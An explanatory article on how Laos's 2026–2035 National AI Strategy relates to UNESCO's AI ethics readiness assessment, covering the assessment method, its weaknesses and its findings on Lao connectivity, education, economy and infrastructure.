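# Laos's National AI Strategy and the UNESCO AI Ethics Readiness Assessment

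## The announcement of 27 January 2026 and its background

The National AI Strategy of Laos is a ten-year government plan for artificial intelligence (AI), covering 2026 to 2035, which the Lao Ministry of Technology and Communications is drafting. On 27 January 2026 the government announced that the strategy would draw on an assessment of how ready Laos is to govern AI ethically. The ministry and UNESCO had hosted the assessment during 2025, using the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) that UNESCO designed for its member states. In September 2026 the Lao cabinet approved a draft of the strategy in principle and sent it back to the ministry for revision. How closely the strategy follows the assessment depends partly on the government's January commitments, which were more limited than some headlines suggested.

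### The workshop in Vientiane

The government made its announcement at a National Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Vientiane, the capital. The ministry and UNESCO organised the event in partnership with the UN Country Team, the group of UN agencies that work in Laos under a Resident Coordinator. Around 250 people took part, according to *Lao PDR sets course for National AI Strategy* (2026) by KPL, the Lao state news agency. Lao PDR stands for Lao People's Democratic Republic, the country's official name. The participants came from ministries, UN agencies, development partners, universities, companies and civil society. Attendance was by invitation. In its notice for the event, UNESCO (2026) planned a plenary session followed by a smaller technical workshop in the afternoon. The main business was launching UNESCO's country report on Laos, which gives the results of the assessment.

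Santisouk Simmalavong, the minister of technology and communications, called the assessment "our strategic compass" and a blueprint for homegrown AI that would respect Lao cultural identity. He expected AI to modernise the economy, agriculture, education, tourism, culture and government, and wanted every citizen to benefit. He also described his ministry as the host and lead implementer of the assessment, according to *Laos reveals AI ethics readiness strategies* in the Vientiane Times, the country's English-language daily. His published remarks discuss building AI and spreading its benefits but don't mention regulation, which UNESCO's report also covers.

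Soohyun Kim, who directs UNESCO's regional office in Bangkok, spoke mostly about research and schools. She argued that AI would bring real social and economic value only if the country invested in research and development. She praised the Lao National Science, Technology and Innovation Strategy for planning a significant rise in such investment by 2040. The government publicly launched that strategy some months later, with 17 programmes and 85 projects, according to *Laos sets national strategy to boost technology, innovation* (2026), a June report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Kim also promised that UNESCO would help turn ethical principles into national policy.

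Bakhodir Burkhanov, the UN Resident Coordinator, emphasized the timing, as Laos was just starting its 10th National Socio-Economic Development Plan, in which the government treats digital transformation as a key driver of growth. The plan runs from 2026 to 2030, according to The Star's *Lao govt sets agenda for self-reliant economy, sustained development* (2026). Burkhanov said the assessment gave the country a structured picture of its readiness, covering ethics, inclusion and coordination between institutions as well as technology.

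Burkhanov had described the UN's role in more detail in an earlier, undated speech to Lao officials, *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*. He said the Country Team's role was to make sure that national strategies work in practice and include everyone, "drawing on global standards and adapting them to local realities". UN agencies had already worked with the government on its 2024 digital economy strategy and a decree on digital transformation. UNESCO was also training 6,200 vocational teachers in AI tools. UNESCO, which assessed Laos, is therefore also one of the government's regular partners in digital policy. This gives it access to the people who write the strategy, though it has no authority over them.

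### What the government promised

KPL reported the government's announcement that its strategy "will draw on findings" from the assessment, but its headline described the strategy as "guided by UNESCO ethics framework". The Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) also used the stronger verb in the body of the article, saying that the strategy "will be guided by findings".

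The two versions use different verbs, and their headlines also have different objects. A ministry that draws on findings may use only some of them, while one that follows a guide takes its direction from it. The findings describe conditions in Laos, such as missing skills or laws, while the ethics framework sets standards for how any state should treat AI. The ministry could keep a promise to draw on the findings by funding more training where skills are scarce, without adopting any of UNESCO's limits on surveillance.

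Neither wording creates a legal duty. The announcement was a statement of intent at a workshop, not a law, a decree or an agreement with UNESCO, and the country report is advice. KPL's text does not list any recommendations that the government accepted, give a deadline, or name anyone to check the finished strategy against the assessment. The cabinet could adopt a strategy that ignored the report without breaking any rule, though doing so would disappoint its partners.

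UNESCO had modest expectations for the launch. Its notice for the workshop described the launch as a "strategic entry point for informing the Government's ongoing work" on the strategy, which the ministry had begun drafting well before UNESCO published anything.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

The assessment is based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It sets out common values and principles for their national laws and policies on AI. Everyone involved in the life of an AI system should respect human rights, protect the environment and ensure diversity, safety and security, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. States should also set up data protection frameworks.

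Policy chapters apply these principles to data governance, gender equality, education, culture, labour markets, the environment, communication and information, health and the economy, according to a UNESCO brochure. On personal data, the member states called for more transparency and more control by the people the data describe, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*.

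The strictest passage in UNESCO's recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring and mass surveillance ...", as quoted in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) by IPS, an international news agency. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour and treating them accordingly. Digital Watch called the passage an explicit ban, but its wording is "should", and states apply the whole text on a "voluntary" basis. IPS pointed out at the time that some UNESCO member states were known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

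The document is weak because UNESCO's members adopted it as a recommendation, which does not bind states, rather than as a convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Kim called it the first and only global normative framework in its field. "Normative" means that it sets a standard of conduct. No court can enforce that standard against Laos, and UNESCO cannot fine a member for ignoring it.

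UNESCO has tried to make up for this with two practical tools, the readiness assessment, which looks at a whole country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which looks at individual AI systems. It presents them as the means of bringing about "real change on the ground". By the time of the Vientiane workshop, 77 countries, eight of them in Southeast Asia, were using UNESCO's tools to inform their AI policies, according to figures KPL published. The figures do not show how many of these countries changed a law or adopted a strategy as a result.

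### Laos and its ministry

Laos is a landlocked member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its population was 6.74 million in the 2025 census, according to The Star's *Laos sees decline in population growth* (2026), and growth has slowed to 0.8 per cent a year. Burkhanov reports that more than 60 per cent of the population is under 35. The World Bank (2026) classes Laos as a lower-middle-income economy. In the Bank's list from the previous year, national income per person was about $2,000, compared with $2,520 in Cambodia and $7,120 in Thailand, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld.

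Laos is a one-party state governed by the Lao People's Revolutionary Party. The party's general secretary, Thongloun Sisoulith, is also president, as KPL's *Laos meets UN criteria for graduation from least developed country status* (2026) shows, and the prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, chairs the cabinet. No legal opposition party exists to ask the ministry why it left out one of UNESCO's recommendations, so pressure to follow the assessment has to come from inside the government or from foreign partners.

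At the workshop, Burkhanov tied the AI plans to another goal for 2026, leaving the group of Least Developed Countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. Laos graduated on 24 November 2026, the ninth country to do so, and 43 countries remain in the group, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026). The UN bases graduation on income per head, health and education, and exposure to economic and environmental shocks. In a joint article summarised in Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026), Burkhanov and the deputy foreign minister, Anouparb Vongnorkeo, wrote that Laos met all three criteria in February 2021 and has continued to meet them. They put the poverty rate at about 15 per cent, down from 46 per cent in 1993.

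After graduating from least developed country status, Laos will eventually lose some of the trade preferences and aid that come with it. WTO members have agreed on a three-year transition during which Laos can still receive technical assistance meant for the poorest countries. The government is planning ten years of AI policy as some of its outside support begins to decline.

The Ministry of Technology and Communications hosted the assessment, is drafting the strategy, and also builds digital services for the state. By March 2025 it had launched 37 digital government systems, for tasks such as tax collection and identity checks, according to The Star's *AI set to advance digital governance, industry, ethics in Laos* (2025). UNESCO's advice on governing AI therefore goes to a ministry that is also a major promoter of the technology.

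The ministry's leadership has been fairly steady. Santisouk was deputy minister in mid-2025, when he spoke about AI at a public dialogue in Vientiane and warned that gaps in access and skills could leave some people behind, according to The Star's *Lao government boosts AI efforts to improve living standards* (2025). He had become minister by the January workshop and still held the post after the cabinet sent the draft back. In October 2026, he addressed a forum on digital transformation as minister, according to Xinhua's *Laos holds high-level forum to advance digital transformation* (2026).

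### How the assessment and the draft overlapped

The main dates are these:

- January 2025: Laos begins the readiness assessment.
- March 2025: by this month the ministry has an official in charge of drafting the AI strategy, who speaks at a workshop held as part of the assessment.
- During 2025: the ministry and UNESCO consult government agencies, companies, universities, civil society and international partners.
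- October 2025: a regional roundtable in Vientiane discusses how developing countries, and Laos in particular, can approach AI governance responsibly and realistically, according to Orlowski (2026), in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable Report*.
- 27 January 2026: the ministry and UNESCO launch the country report, and the government makes its announcement. In the same week a deputy minister, Keovisouk Solaphom, confirms that drafting continues, as reported in The Star's *Lao govt sets 2026 as decisive year for digital transformation* (2026).
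- 22–23 September 2026: the cabinet approves the draft strategy in principle, one of several plans and bills on the agenda listed in Xinhua's *Lao gov't discusses key socio-economic priorities* (2026). It tells the ministry to revise the text in line with cabinet members' proposals, according to the Russian government newspaper, in Российская газета's *Лаос принял программу ускоренного развития спутниковых технологий и ИИ* (2026).

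UNESCO's assessment and the government's strategy were prepared side by side for about a year, and some of the same people worked on both, although the January headlines suggest that UNESCO reported first and the government then wrote its strategy. The Star names the drafter who spoke in March 2025 as Bounpasith Phisamay. UNESCO's notice for the January workshop lists the ministry's contact as Phonpasit Phissamay, an assistant minister, who is probably the same person under another spelling.

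Burkhanov had also cited the assessment's findings before the launch, in his earlier speech to an audience that included a deputy minister and senior ministry officials. UNESCO's assessors knew about the draft strategy. The 72-page country report, UNESCO's *LAO P.D.R. Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), describes the government as writing a National AI Strategy.

This overlap gave the assessment more chances to influence the strategy than a report delivered at the end would have had, but it also makes the influence harder to prove. Where the strategy and the country report agree, the ministry may have taken the point from UNESCO, or UNESCO may have heard it from the ministry during the consultations. Some aims, such as training more specialists, are common enough in national AI plans that the ministry could have arrived at them independently.

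## How UNESCO's readiness assessment works

Laos's assessment used a questionnaire and procedure that UNESCO offers to all its member states. The method comes from paragraph 49 of the UNESCO Recommendation, in which the member states accepted that they would not all be equally ready to carry it out. UNESCO was to develop a tool to help interested states in "identifying their status at specific moments of their readiness trajectory". Readiness here means readiness to carry out the Recommendation, so a country with fast computers and many engineers could still be unready if it had no law on personal data.

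### Origin and editions

According to the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), UNESCO staff wrote a first draft of the method after desk research. More than 20 experts, serving as individuals and not as government representatives, then split into five groups, each discussing one part of the draft. UNESCO launched the method on 13 December 2022 at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Prague, and published the text the following year.

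The 2023 text still appears to be the only edition, although UNESCO is working on changes. In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) listed "refining the methodology" and synthesizing the assessments finished so far among the aims of a six-country project. AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reports that UNESCO launched another assessment in May 2026.

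Much of the funding for this work comes from donors, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (a US charity), the Japanese government and the European Commission. UNESCO adapts each assessment to the available budget, so countries that use the same questionnaire may get assessments of quite different depth.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire has about 180 questions and sub-questions. It starts with five general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI and what makes AI hard to regulate. UNESCO groups the rest into five dimensions.

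| Dimension | Categories of question | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI policy and regulation; data protection; data sharing; public procurement; freedom of information; due process and accountability; online safety; skills in the public sector | 60 |
| Social and cultural | Diversity and equality; public engagement and trust; environment; health; culture | 40 |
| Scientific and educational | Research and innovation; education | 40 |
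| Economic | Labour markets; companies' spending on AI services; investment and output | 10 |
| Technical | Infrastructure and connectivity; standards; computing capabilities; official statistics | 25 |

The legal dimension is the largest, and it covers personal data in the most detail. If a country has a data protection law, the assessors record whether people can have their data deleted, whether health data get special protection and whether victims of a violation can claim compensation. On procurement, they check whether officials need special approval before buying an AI system. On accountability, they check whether people can obtain redress for harm that AI causes and whether courts or regulators can demand information about how a system works. Ten sub-questions cover the national AI strategy, if there is one.

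Much of the social and cultural dimension is about who takes part in the digital economy, including the gaps in internet use between men and women and between towns and villages. The assessors also check whether online material exists to train AI systems in the country's official languages and in its indigenous ones, and whether the government has a policy on using AI to preserve minority and indigenous languages. They look for policies on the environmental effects of AI, on digital health and on using AI to preserve cultural heritage.

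For the scientific and educational dimension, assessors collect figures on research spending, publications, patents, graduates and doctorates, and on schools with computers and internet access. They also check whether students learn about the ethics of AI as well as the technology. The short economic dimension covers the demand for AI skills, whether the government has a plan for workers whose jobs AI affects, and whether companies buy their AI services at home or abroad. The technical dimension covers electricity, mobile coverage, download speeds, data centres and the quality of government statistics.

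None of the questionnaire's 180 questions is about whether the government uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, the two uses that the UNESCO Recommendation rejects. A government could therefore answer every question truthfully without discussing its own surveillance. For the questions on online safety, assessors record whether the country has a procedure for taking down hate speech and false information, when it applies and what internet companies must do. They do not have to record whether officials also use the procedure to remove lawful criticism.

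### Two questions worked through

UNESCO divides its questions into qualitative ones, which need a written answer, and quantitative ones, which need a number.

One of the five general questions is a qualitative one about whether the government tells people when it uses AI in public services to profile them or make decisions about them. Profiling could include predicting which taxpayers are likely to cheat. UNESCO names no dataset for this question, so the assessors have to work out the answer themselves. A careful team would first ask each ministry which of its services use AI in this way. It would then look for a rule that requires officials to tell the people affected, and check some forms or decision letters to see whether officials follow it.

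A bare "no" would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the government profiles people without telling them or that it has no such systems. UNESCO encourages assessors to add detail for this reason, and to explain whether a gap comes from a lack of money or skills or from a political obstacle, since each may need a different remedy. Many countries would probably have to answer "no". *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and territories and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

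Quantitative questions, such as the gap in internet use between rural and urban areas, are much simpler to answer. UNESCO refers assessors to statistics from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, where they look up the two percentages and subtract one from the other. For Kenya, UNESCO puts internet connectivity at 17 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in urban ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. It concluded that rural researchers in Kenya need secure and affordable infrastructure close to where they live. The gap alone would not support that conclusion, because people may be offline for lack of signal, money or interest. Assessors have to read it alongside other answers, such as the share of the population with electricity or mobile coverage.

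UNESCO fills in many of these numbers in advance and lets countries correct them. Where an international dataset leaves a country out, the assessors can use local data, even if the figures are not fully comparable. This matters for a country like Laos because several of the datasets come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries to which Laos does not belong. Other indicators, such as the number of "grandmasters" per head on the data science competition website Kaggle, are not very informative for a small, poor country.

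*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) examined how other readiness assessments treat Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. It concluded that they capture African states poorly and need more qualitative analysis of each country's strategies and governance. UNESCO's method suits such countries better than a purely statistical index would, because many of its questions need a written answer.

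### From the launch event to the roadmap

UNESCO describes the procedure in an annex written for its field offices, which may adapt it to each country:

1. UNESCO selects the country, after consulting its field offices or at the country's own request.
2. UNESCO seeks the support of senior politicians, so that government agencies will cooperate. It also sets up a National Stakeholder Team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, several ministries, academics, civil society and business.
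3. UNESCO may hire a local consultant to coordinate the team and combine its members' work. Staff at headquarters help, sometimes with an independent expert on AI ethics.
4. A national launch event follows, at which UNESCO trains the team and everyone agrees on a plan of work.
5. The team may hold a workshop halfway through to discuss what is missing. Senior officials can help at this point with data that the team has found hard to gather.
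6. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft of the country report and hears comments from a wider group.
7. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report includes a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the country, which suggests the institutions it should build or strengthen.

A country can ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment later and measure its progress on the roadmap. UNESCO wants the process to be cyclical, but it sets no date for a second round.

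The methodology is inconsistent about who fills in the questionnaire. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with support from the stakeholder team, but in the annex, that team, which includes government officials, leads and the consultant is optional.

Practice has varied too. In Chile, one of the first countries to use the method, a consultancy drafted the country report, according to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, which also calls the science ministry's cooperation "indispensable". For India's assessment, UNESCO (2026) worked with a law firm, Ikigai Law, and with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for promoting AI. The Lao ministry's role as lead implementer is closer to the procedure in the annex.

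Each country also decides the scale of its consultation. Foresight Consulting (2024), which worked on Chile's assessment, involved more than 300 experts from government, universities and civil society. The science ministry held roundtables in different regions on six themes, including work, democracy and the environment. Participants imagined how AI might develop in Chile by 2050, then worked backwards to what the country should do now. The annex requires less, and a country could follow it by holding only a launch event, one concluding workshop and whatever meetings the team thought necessary in between.

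### No ranking, pass mark or enforcement

UNESCO states that it does not aim to rank countries, but it leaves room for comparing them on specific topics so that they can learn from one another. Some of the answers are scores from other organisations' indexes, such as the UN's index of online participation in government, but the methodology has no formula for combining them into a total and no threshold above which a country counts as ready. In a review of ways to evaluate AI policy, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) calls the method "a diagnostic country process" and contrasts it with a fixed rubric for comparing the content of policies.

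*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores and ranks countries on 38 indicators based on the principles of the same UNESCO Recommendation. It also deducts points when its researchers find credible evidence that a government uses AI systems with unacceptable risks. The average score in 2026 was about 35 out of 100. Researchers can publish such a score without a government's consent, whereas UNESCO needs the government to share its files and later act on the advice.

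The lack of a ranking probably makes that cooperation easier to get. Foresight Consulting found that countries may resist an assessment when they expect to do badly on some indicators. However, there is also no single number for measuring progress, so a Lao minister cannot promise to raise the country's score by 2035, and a critic cannot show that it has fallen. Anyone who wants to know whether the National AI Strategy follows the assessment has to compare the two documents point by point.

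UNESCO cannot enforce the roadmap. The methodology sets no deadline for a government to respond, does not require it to explain why it rejected a recommendation, and sets no penalty for ignoring the whole report. UNESCO can offer training and advice to address the gaps the assessment finds.

### The Ethical Impact Assessment

Paragraph 50 of the Recommendation called for UNESCO's other tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which assesses individual AI systems. It is meant mainly for officials who buy AI systems for the government, though companies can use it too.

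The first part covers whether the project should go ahead. The officials describe the system and its purpose, and explain why AI is a proportionate way to achieve it. They must also establish that nobody will use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, the subject the readiness questionnaire leaves out. In the second part, they go through UNESCO's principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight, and record for each one what safeguards exist and what good or harm the system could do.

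Suppose a tax office wants to buy software that picks out suspicious returns. A readiness assessment would cover whether the country has rules for buying AI. In an Ethical Impact Assessment, the tax office would have to find out whether taxpayers can challenge the software's output, what data the supplier trained it on and whether it treats some groups unfairly. Officials often can't answer such questions alone, so UNESCO suggests they send parts of the assessment form to the companies bidding for the contract. Officials should start the form before the purchase and return to it at regular intervals once the system is in use. UNESCO also encourages governments to publish the completed forms.

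According to the annex, UNESCO presents the Ethical Impact Assessment at the concluding workshop of a readiness assessment, and the stakeholder team discusses whether to adopt it. A readiness assessment does not examine the Lao ministry's digital government systems individually, so a favourable country report would not show that any of them was safe or fair.

### Criticisms of the method

Scholars appear to have written little about UNESCO's method. Most accounts of how it works in practice come from UNESCO or firms it worked with, and both have an interest in its success. The main objections are therefore based largely on the text of the methodology and on what the consultants in Chile experienced.

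Governments help to assess themselves. Officials sit on the stakeholder team, supply much of the evidence and comment on the draft. In India, the government programme that promotes AI helped to develop the report, as CADE Project's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) shows. Chile's experience suggests how this could distort the results. Foresight Consulting found that officials were hard to reach individually, but that in a committee with other ministries they were eager to talk about their use of AI, "even if they are not" using any. The firm got them talking by not presenting its questions as an evaluation, an approach that can produce exaggeration as well as information.

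As a check on the government, UNESCO's methodology provides for academics, civil society and companies on the team, and for an outside consultant. UNESCO also points to the publication of the reports and to a peer review at its 2025 global forum. These are real checks, but they depend on people who are willing to contradict the government. The consultants in Chile noted that participants in such consultations are typically self-selected and may not represent society. In a one-party state such as Laos, academics and civil society groups may also be reluctant to disagree with a ministry in public. An outside consultant therefore matters more in Laos, but the annex makes that post optional.

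Assessors may also leave questions unanswered. Because the questionnaire is so long, UNESCO asks only for enough information to cover every category under each dimension. That is reasonable for a country with few statisticians, and UNESCO hopes the gaps will encourage governments to collect better data. But the rule also allows a team to skip an awkward question and answer an easier one in the same category. A team could even omit the question about telling people when AI profiles them without answering another in its place, because it is one of the five general questions, which do not belong to any dimension.

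The third weakness is that assessors can record a law more easily than its effects. They can answer most of the sub-questions on data protection by reading the statute. No question covers how many complaints the data protection authority has handled or whether it has ever fined anyone. On freedom of information, UNESCO refers assessors to an international rating of such laws, but instructs them in a footnote to report only whether a law exists, not how it scores.

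The gap between law and practice is wide in many countries. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a country had an active framework for some area of AI policy. The figure was 45 per cent in the Global South.

UNESCO added sub-questions so that assessors would look beyond whether a law exists. After almost every question about a law or policy, they must state whether anyone has assessed its efficacy. This is useful when such a study exists, but otherwise the assessors can write "no" and move on, and the country report will describe the law without evidence of how officials apply it. Countries with new laws and few researchers are the least likely to have such studies, so the quality of their reports depends on whether assessors use the freedom UNESCO gives them to go beyond the questions and investigate how the laws work in practice.

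## What the assessment found in Laos

UNESCO found strong interest in AI among Lao officials, academics and companies, but few of the skills, data and networks they would need to build or govern it. It also concluded that Laos had general laws on data and cybercrime but none on AI transparency, accountability for AI or redress for automated decisions. The executive summary of the country report doesn't quantify these gaps, but statistics from UN officials, the ministry and international indexes give a better idea of their size.

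### Rural access and the Lao language

UNESCO says rural communities have little access to digital technology because of missing infrastructure, high costs and low digital literacy. New phone masts alone won't help families who can't afford data or have never used a website.

Burkhanov reports that internet use rose from 39 per cent of the population in 2019 to over 64 per cent in 2023. It has hardly changed since. It was 63.6 per cent at the start of 2025, according to The Star's *Digital growth in Laos with internet faster by 17.8 per cent* (2025), and the ministry's figures for 2026 are 63 or 64 per cent. Either growth has stopped, or the agencies keep repeating much the same estimate.

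The Star also reported that 2.85 million people were offline. That number is based on a population of about 7.8 million, but the 2025 census counted 6.74 million. If both the percentage and the census are right, about 2.45 million people were offline.

UNESCO credited Laos with progress on including women. Burkhanov put the ratio of female to male internet users at 0.93, which would mean roughly 62 per cent of women and 66 per cent of men are online. He described rural communities as "much less connected" but gave no figure for the gap. He also reported that people were worried about misinformation, bias and a lack of transparency, and that public trust in digital services was fragile. Laos has digital health projects and some efforts to deal with the environmental effects of technology, but UNESCO found that neither focused on AI.

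UNESCO's other main cultural finding was that native Lao researchers play too small a part in building Lao datasets and language software. AI language systems learn from large collections of text, and they work badly in languages that have little good text. UNESCO saw a risk to "linguistic sovereignty", a country's control over how technology treats its language, and feared that systems would neglect local dialects, norms and values.

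Collecting more text will not solve this problem if the text is poor. Savankhone Razmountry, president of the Lao Journalists' Association, warned that relying on unverified data and mixed-language sources can lead to errors, particularly in journalism, KPL reported in *Australia Backs Laos in Advancing High-Quality Lao Language Data for AI Development*. He was speaking at a workshop where linguists, writers and AI developers compared ways of improving Lao datasets. Checking text is slow and requires people who know Lao well, so the shortage of Lao researchers that UNESCO raised also affects data quality.

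### Schools, universities and research

According to UNESCO, Lao university departments of computer science and software engineering are small and often work in isolation from other disciplines. This particularly hinders the development of AI in the Lao language, which needs linguists as well as programmers. Burkhanov added that universities have few AI departments, and that language barriers and a lack of teachers hold back science and engineering.

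UNESCO said mildly that research output "needs some improvement". The Network Readiness Index's *Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2025), part of a yearly comparison of how countries use digital technology, shows a weaker record. It ranks Laos 105th for scientific publications on AI, with a score of 0.56 out of 100, and 117th for contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Burkhanov put research funding at under 1 per cent of GDP, but the index has no figure for Lao research spending, so it is hard to tell how far under.

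UNESCO welcomed the new AI and computing lessons in Lao schools, but wanted the government to monitor closely whether they work. Only about 5 per cent of primary schools have internet access, according to Burkhanov. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in a brief on digital education in Laos that 87 per cent of teachers had received no training in information and communication technology in two years. Most rarely used technology in class, and many doubted that it helped. In more than a third of primary classes, one teacher teaches several grades at once.

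UNICEF's figures also suggest that part of the teacher shortage comes from poor distribution. Fifty-nine per cent of primary schools have either too many or too few teachers on the state payroll, and moving teachers between schools could cover 85 per cent of the deficit. Most of the understaffed schools are small, rural and poor, so the government would have to persuade teachers to move to places where they may not want to live.

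Laos ranks 42nd in the Network Readiness Index for ICT skills in its education system, which the index lists as one of the country's strengths. The country profile has no test results to support that ranking, which is hard to reconcile with schools that have neither an internet connection nor trained teachers.

The shortage extends to the workforce, where only 1 per cent of people work in ICT. South Korea's aid agency is paying $9.9 million for a project that includes a digital skills training centre, according to the Laotian Times' *Lao Language to Be Integrated into New AI System for Greater Fluency* (2025).

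### A small digital economy

The digital economy contributes 3 per cent of Lao GDP, and the government's digital economy strategy aims to raise that share. The Laotian Times reported projections of 7 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2040. To reach 7 per cent, the share would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030.

UNESCO blames the small size of the digital economy on limited infrastructure, low investment in ICT and a large informal sector, made up of businesses that are not officially registered or regulated. These businesses usually keep few digital records, so they have little data for an AI system to use. UNESCO also found few start-ups and little domestic investment. Most foreign investment goes into extracting natural resources.

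Some larger companies have begun to use AI, mainly in telecommunications, banking, logistics and manufacturing. The Star reported in March 2025 that factories use it to predict when machines will need maintenance, check quality and manage supply chains. It is unclear how common this is. In the Network Readiness Index, Laos ranks 35th for adopting emerging technologies, but last of 127 economies for how businesses use and invest in digital technology. It scores 0.19 out of 100 for the size of its market for cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). The first ranking is therefore weak evidence that Lao business is ahead of most of the world, although a few advanced firms could exist alongside many that have no website.

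Foreign platforms dominate the market. UNESCO warned that if this continues, it could stop local developers from building skills and products. The argument is plausible, since developers learn by running services that people use. However, foreign platforms also give Lao customers and small firms services that no local company could offer soon, and restricting them would hurt a country with so few programmers. UNESCO's evidence supports helping local developers more clearly than keeping foreign platforms out.

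UNESCO found that budget shortfalls threaten the long-term survival of Laos's e-government projects. The ministry's dozens of digital systems need money for maintenance and security every year. Despite these systems, Laos still ranks only 123rd for government online services in the Network Readiness Index.

### Networks, data centres and computing power

UNESCO was most emphatic about infrastructure, citing a "critical need" for a firm commitment to funding. It listed the need for reliable networks, data centres, stronger cybersecurity and affordable computing power for people who work on AI. Without affordable computing, a Lao university could train specialists who would then lack the means to practise.

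Laos ranks 115th in the Network Readiness Index for international internet bandwidth and 119th for cybersecurity. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, reports that 41 per cent of the 1,000 most-visited websites are available from a server inside the country, below its target of 50 per cent. Data for the other sites has to cross a border, which tends to make them slower and more expensive to reach.

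Laos does have one advantage, its abundant hydropower. *AI Governance in the Lao PDR* (Orlowski, 2026), an account of the October 2025 roundtable in Vientiane, suggests that this could make the country a regional host for data centres. It also proposes sharing computing facilities with neighbouring countries to cut costs. Cheap electricity would remove a major obstacle, but a data centre also needs fast connections, security and skilled staff, all of which UNESCO found lacking. A foreign company could supply these for its own data centre without making computing cheaper for Lao researchers.

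Figures for mobile coverage seem to contradict one another. The minister announces new ones around National Digital Day. KPL's *Laos Strengthens Commitment to Digital Transformation on National Digital Day* gives those for early 2025, and its *Lao PDR Marks National Digital Day, Accelerates Digital Transformation* gives those for January 2026. The Vientiane Times published another set from the ministry in 2026.

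| Source | 4G coverage | 5G coverage | What the 4G figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPL, early 2025 | 78% | Vientiane and four provinces | Not stated |
| KPL, January 2026 | 76% | 59 districts | Villages |
| Vientiane Times, 2026 | 78% | 18% of urban areas | Villages |
| Internet Society | 98% | 27% | Probably people |

The largest disagreement, between 78 and 98 per cent for 4G coverage, arises mostly because one figure is the share of villages covered and the other is the share of people. For example, if eight of a district's ten villages have a 4G signal, and 9,800 of its 10,000 inhabitants live in those eight, coverage is 80 per cent by village and 98 per cent by population. Phone companies build masts where most customers live, so the population figure is nearly always higher.

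This may not explain the whole gap. For both national figures to be right, the average village without 4G would need about one-fourteenth the population of the average village with it. Some remote villages are that small, but probably not all of them. The Internet Society may also use a broader definition of coverage than the ministry.

The 5G figures are even harder to compare. A district can count as having 5G when only one town in it has a signal, so 5G could reach 59 districts but only 18 per cent of urban areas. Journalists also sometimes change the unit. The Laotian Times' *Laos Sets Digital Transformation as Key Driver of Modernization* reports 5G in "59 major cities", but a country of under seven million people is unlikely to have that many. The ministry's figure for fibre-optic cable fell from 97,153 kilometres in early 2025 to "over 36,000" a year later. The later figure is for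 the national network, while the earlier one may include local lines.

If 98 per cent of people live within reach of 4G but only about 64 per cent use the internet, a third of the population is offline for reasons other than coverage, such as cost or a lack of skills. A basic mobile internet package costs 2.27 per cent of average income, according to the Internet Society, but a much larger share of a poor farmer's income. Older networks also make the coverage figures confusing. Orlowski counts mobile coverage of about 96 per cent among the country's advantages but does not specify the kind of network. The ministry reports 2G coverage in 98 per cent of villages, but 2G was built for calls and text messages and is too slow for most AI services.

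The village figures are more useful than the population figures for planning rural AI services. They show that more than a fifth of villages would need a new or better network before anyone there could use such a service on a phone.

### The recommendations

The country report spends 12 pages mapping the organisations involved in AI in Laos, more than it gives to any of the five dimensions. UNESCO's recommendations come later and take up seven pages, followed by a two-page plan for phasing them. Some Lao officials and businesspeople heard preliminary recommendations before publication, when Phinith Chanthalangsy of UNESCO presented them at a workshop on AI and digital trade, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on e-commerce. A deputy director from the ministry's digital technology department also took part.

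Burkhanov summarised the recommendations as better coordination, investment in people and governance that involves several sectors. One key recommendation is that Laos should either create a National AI Council or add AI to the work of an existing coordinating body, because ministries, universities and businesses often write separate digital or AI strategies with little contact between them. Two ministries might then pay for similar datasets in incompatible formats, or compete for the same few specialists.

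A new council would be a visible body dedicated to AI and could include universities, companies and civil society. But it would need staff and a budget, both of which are scarce in Laos, and it could become one more body for the others to coordinate with. An existing body would be quicker and cheaper to use, but AI would share the agenda with other issues, and the members might all be officials. The choice of leader matters in either case. If the Ministry of Technology and Communications ran the council, the government's main promoter of AI would also coordinate oversight of AI.

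The executive summary contains further advice, though it is less specific:

- Rural access: keep investing in local capacity, outreach and public trust.
- Language: develop datasets and language software that reflect Lao culture.
- Education: give university teaching and research strong support, and monitor the new school lessons.
- Infrastructure: fund networks, data centres, cybersecurity and affordable computing.

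These aims are reasonable, but it would be hard to prove that a government had ignored them, because almost any spending on schools or networks would count as following the advice. By contrast, anyone can check whether Laos has set up the council or given its task to another body.

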